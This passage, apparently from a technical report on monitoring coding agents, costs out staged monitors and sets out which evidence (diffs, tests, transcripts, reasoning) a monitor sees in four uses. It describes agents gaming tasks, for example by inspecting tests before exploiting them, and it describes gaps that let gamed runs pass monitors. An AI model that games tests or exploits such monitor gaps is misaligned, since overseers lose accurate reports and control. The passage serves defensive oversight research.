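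The formula needs a probability for each finding, and a model's stated confidence may be a poor estimate of it. A team can check this by recording how often findings the model rates at around 30 percent turn out to be right. A correct finding can also have negative value. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, which might not be worth the time it takes to read about.

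### The cost of reading in stages

A monitor can give every run a quick reading and save the full transcript for runs that look suspicious. The average cost per run is then:

average cost = cost of quick reading + share escalated × cost of full reading

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose the quick reading uses 2,500 input tokens, about the size of Kumar's largest prompts, and produces 100 output tokens, while the full reading uses 90,000 and produces 2,000. The 90,000 is near the 84,000 to 91,000 tokens that GPT-4.1 used per case when Guo and colleagues gave it tools.

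- A quick reading costs $0.020 for input and $0.004 for output, or $0.024.
- A full reading costs $0.72 for input and $0.08 for output, or $0.80.
- If the monitor escalates 10 percent of runs, the average cost is $0.024 + 0.10 × $0.80 = $0.104.

The staged monitor costs $1,040 for 10,000 runs, compared with $8,000 for reading every run in full. Full readings account for $800 of the $1,040, so the share of runs escalated matters more than the price of the quick reading. Halving that share would save $400, while using Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the quick reading, at Anthropic's listed prices of $3 and $15 per million tokens, would save $150.

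Auto mode instead has both stages read the same evidence. The provider can store the input after the first stage, and reading stored input with Fable 5.2 costs only $0.20 per million tokens. For a 10,000-token transcript, the first reading would cost about $0.08 and the second about $0.002, before any charges for storage and output. The second reading adds little to the cost, but the system still pays to read the whole transcript on every run. Starting with a smaller set of evidence is cheaper if most runs never need the rest.

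Human review may cost more than either reading. If a person spent ten minutes on each of 200 runs flagged by the full readings, the review would take about 33 hours.

A staged monitor also can't catch gaming that the quick reading clears. If the quick reading escalates 70 percent of gamed runs and the full reading confirms 90 percent of those, the system catches 63 percent of gamed runs. Giving a full reading to a random 1 percent of the 9,000 cleared runs would cost only $72, but if 60 of the cleared runs were gamed, the sample would contain 0.6 of them on average. The money might be better spent examining cleared runs on tasks with known loopholes.

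### A procedure for choosing the evidence

Jarmak recommends giving each check to the simplest mechanism that can perform it. The following procedure applies that principle to code monitoring. It combines methods from several studies, but nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. Name the decision, the person or program that will act on it, and the cost of a miss and a false alarm. Deciding whether to merge code requires different evidence from deciding whether an agent cheated.
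2. Gather the harness's records and run independent checks, such as held-out tests and a comparison of the test files with the originals. Record which versions of the code, test and environment produced each result. If a program can settle the decision from these results, let it.
3. If the decision is still open, give the monitor the task text, the agent's instructions and the complete diff. Ask it to quote any suspicious code, supply an input on which the code fails, and give the most plausible honest explanation. Run the input before acting on the answer.
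4. If the case is still unresolved, or if motive matters, add the transcript and reasoning. Label the text the agent wrote. Record the monitor's score before and after it reads that text.
5. Ask separately whether the work is defective, whether the agent gamed the task, and whether its report was accurate. Allow "uncertain" as an answer to each.

Evidence that has been checked can still mislead if the problem it shows has nothing to do with the agent's work. In Guo and colleagues' study, an unrelated execution error caused the reviewer to reject four of five correct patches. A monitor should therefore test whether the same failure occurs without the patch.

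In TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues found that successful judges quoted specific code, worked out its consequences and compared it with legitimate alternatives. The questions in step 3 reflect this behavior. Kumar suspects that models confuse changed lines with the surrounding code, so marking the changes clearly may also help.

The difference between the two scores in step 4 shows how much the agent's account influenced the verdict. If suspicion falls sharply because the agent cited a test result, the monitor can check it against the harness's records. A person should review the case if suspicion falls because the agent sounded confident.

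A monitor should also answer "uncertain" when its verdict changes on a second reading. In TRACE, repeated readings by the same model agreed about 90 percent of the time overall, but only 57 percent on runtime manipulation. A different model may not provide an independent check. The three best judges agreed in 91 percent of cases even though the best scored only 63 percent, so they probably shared many mistakes.

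Someone has to resolve each uncertain verdict. In Guo and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 was uncertain about 40 of 61 correct patches when it had unchecked notes. Uncertainty is better than rejecting correct patches, but a team that sent all 40 to people would save little time. Frequent uncertainty about the same point suggests that the system needs another check, such as a test for that requirement.

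### Four uses

A merge gate should rely mainly on tests, static analysis, the diff and repository lookup. It usually doesn't need the agent's reasoning. The gate must also be able to stop the merge, because, as Jarmak points out, a review can record a rejection while the system carries on.

The first priority for a training signal is that neither gaming nor an honest error earns reward. Developers can often use secret tests to withhold reward in both cases without deciding which occurred. The monitor's judgment about motive is more useful for finding loopholes to close than for setting the reward. Developers should also keep at least one detector out of training.

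Basing a training signal on the agent's reasoning is especially risky, because a faulty reward can change what the agent does while its reasoning still looks honest. Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the length task's prompt so that the reward no longer contradicted the instructions. The average monitorability score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19. The reasoning can therefore be uninformative even when the agent isn't openly disobeying the prompt.

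A benchmark audit should begin with the tasks. Bercovich and colleagues confirmed exploits in 13 to 24 percent of the tasks in each of the five benchmarks they examined. The exploits were specific to individual tasks, so fixing the shared harness would not remove them. After checking the tasks, auditors can concentrate on runs that passed, because a failed attempt to cheat doesn't inflate the score. To learn how often the agent tries to cheat, they also have to examine the runs that failed.

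Audits can usually wait for results, so they can use batch processing, which makes broad reading affordable. Anthropic's price sheet lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at half price for batches. At that price, reading all 10,000 runs in full would cost about $1,500, though Sonnet 4.5 is an older model and may miss more than Fable 5.2 would. Auditors may also be able to compare several attempts at the same task.

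Incident investigators need the fullest evidence because they have to explain what the agent knew and when. They should read the relevant transcripts themselves and use a model's summary as a guide to where to look. They should pay particular attention to the early steps. Belenky and colleagues measured how much each action influenced their small detector and found that the first fifth of each gaming run accounted for about 54 percent of the total. Agents often inspected the tests before exploiting them. If the agent is still available, investigators can also rerun it under changed conditions.

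The three prime counters show how the same code can lead to different actions. The reviewer has the held-out test for n = 127, which all three versions fail.

| Version | Merge gate | Training signal | Benchmark audit | Incident inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | Reject | Give no reward, and vary the test inputs | Count as gaming | Find out why the agent chose the shortcut |
| Off-by-one | Reject | Give no reward | Count as an honest failure | Treat as an honest error unless the record shows the agent knew |
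| Four-divisor | Reject | Give no reward, and mark motive uncertain | Count as a failure with unresolved motive | Check whether the agent saw a wrong count and failed to report it |

The failed test is enough for the merge gate in all of these cases, so it doesn't need a language model. Without that test, the table version would still be obvious from the code, and a monitor might expose the other two faults by supplying an input on which each version fails.

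Settling the motive behind the four-divisor version matters mainly for the incident inquiry. If the harness discarded the outputs that would show whether the agent saw a wrong count, "uncertain" may be the only justified answer.

### When to show everything and when to show less

Showing the monitor everything makes most sense when motive matters and there are few cases. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents' interest in the scorer was clear only from their reasoning, and someone choosing the evidence in advance could easily have left that reasoning out.

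Small omissions can matter even in routine monitoring. Belenky and colleagues deleted from each run the one action that most influenced their detector. GPT-5.4's true positive rate, at a 5 percent false positive rate, then fell from 71 to 60 percent. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the cut-off was based on few honest runs, but the drop shows the risk of letting a program decide which steps a monitor needs.

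Full access works best with a capable monitor and an agent whose training has not taught it to hide its reasons. It is also safer when a person can check important verdicts and when the transcript contains little text from strangers.

Showing a monitor less makes the most sense for narrow decisions that a system makes thousands of times a day, such as those in auto mode. Small monitors stand to gain more from a short input, because persuasive reasoning misled small models more often in the experiments. Withholding text also helps when an outsider might have planted instructions in it.

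Kumar's results add some support. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on issues that depended on surrounding code fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when the prompt included extracts of that code. But the extracts may have pushed part of the diff out of the prompt, and even the smallest prompt included a model-written summary of the change, which Kumar credits with reducing fabricated findings. The experiment is therefore better evidence for choosing context carefully than for removing it.

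A system can show a monitor very little and still store the whole run, so an investigator can later look up outputs the monitor never saw.
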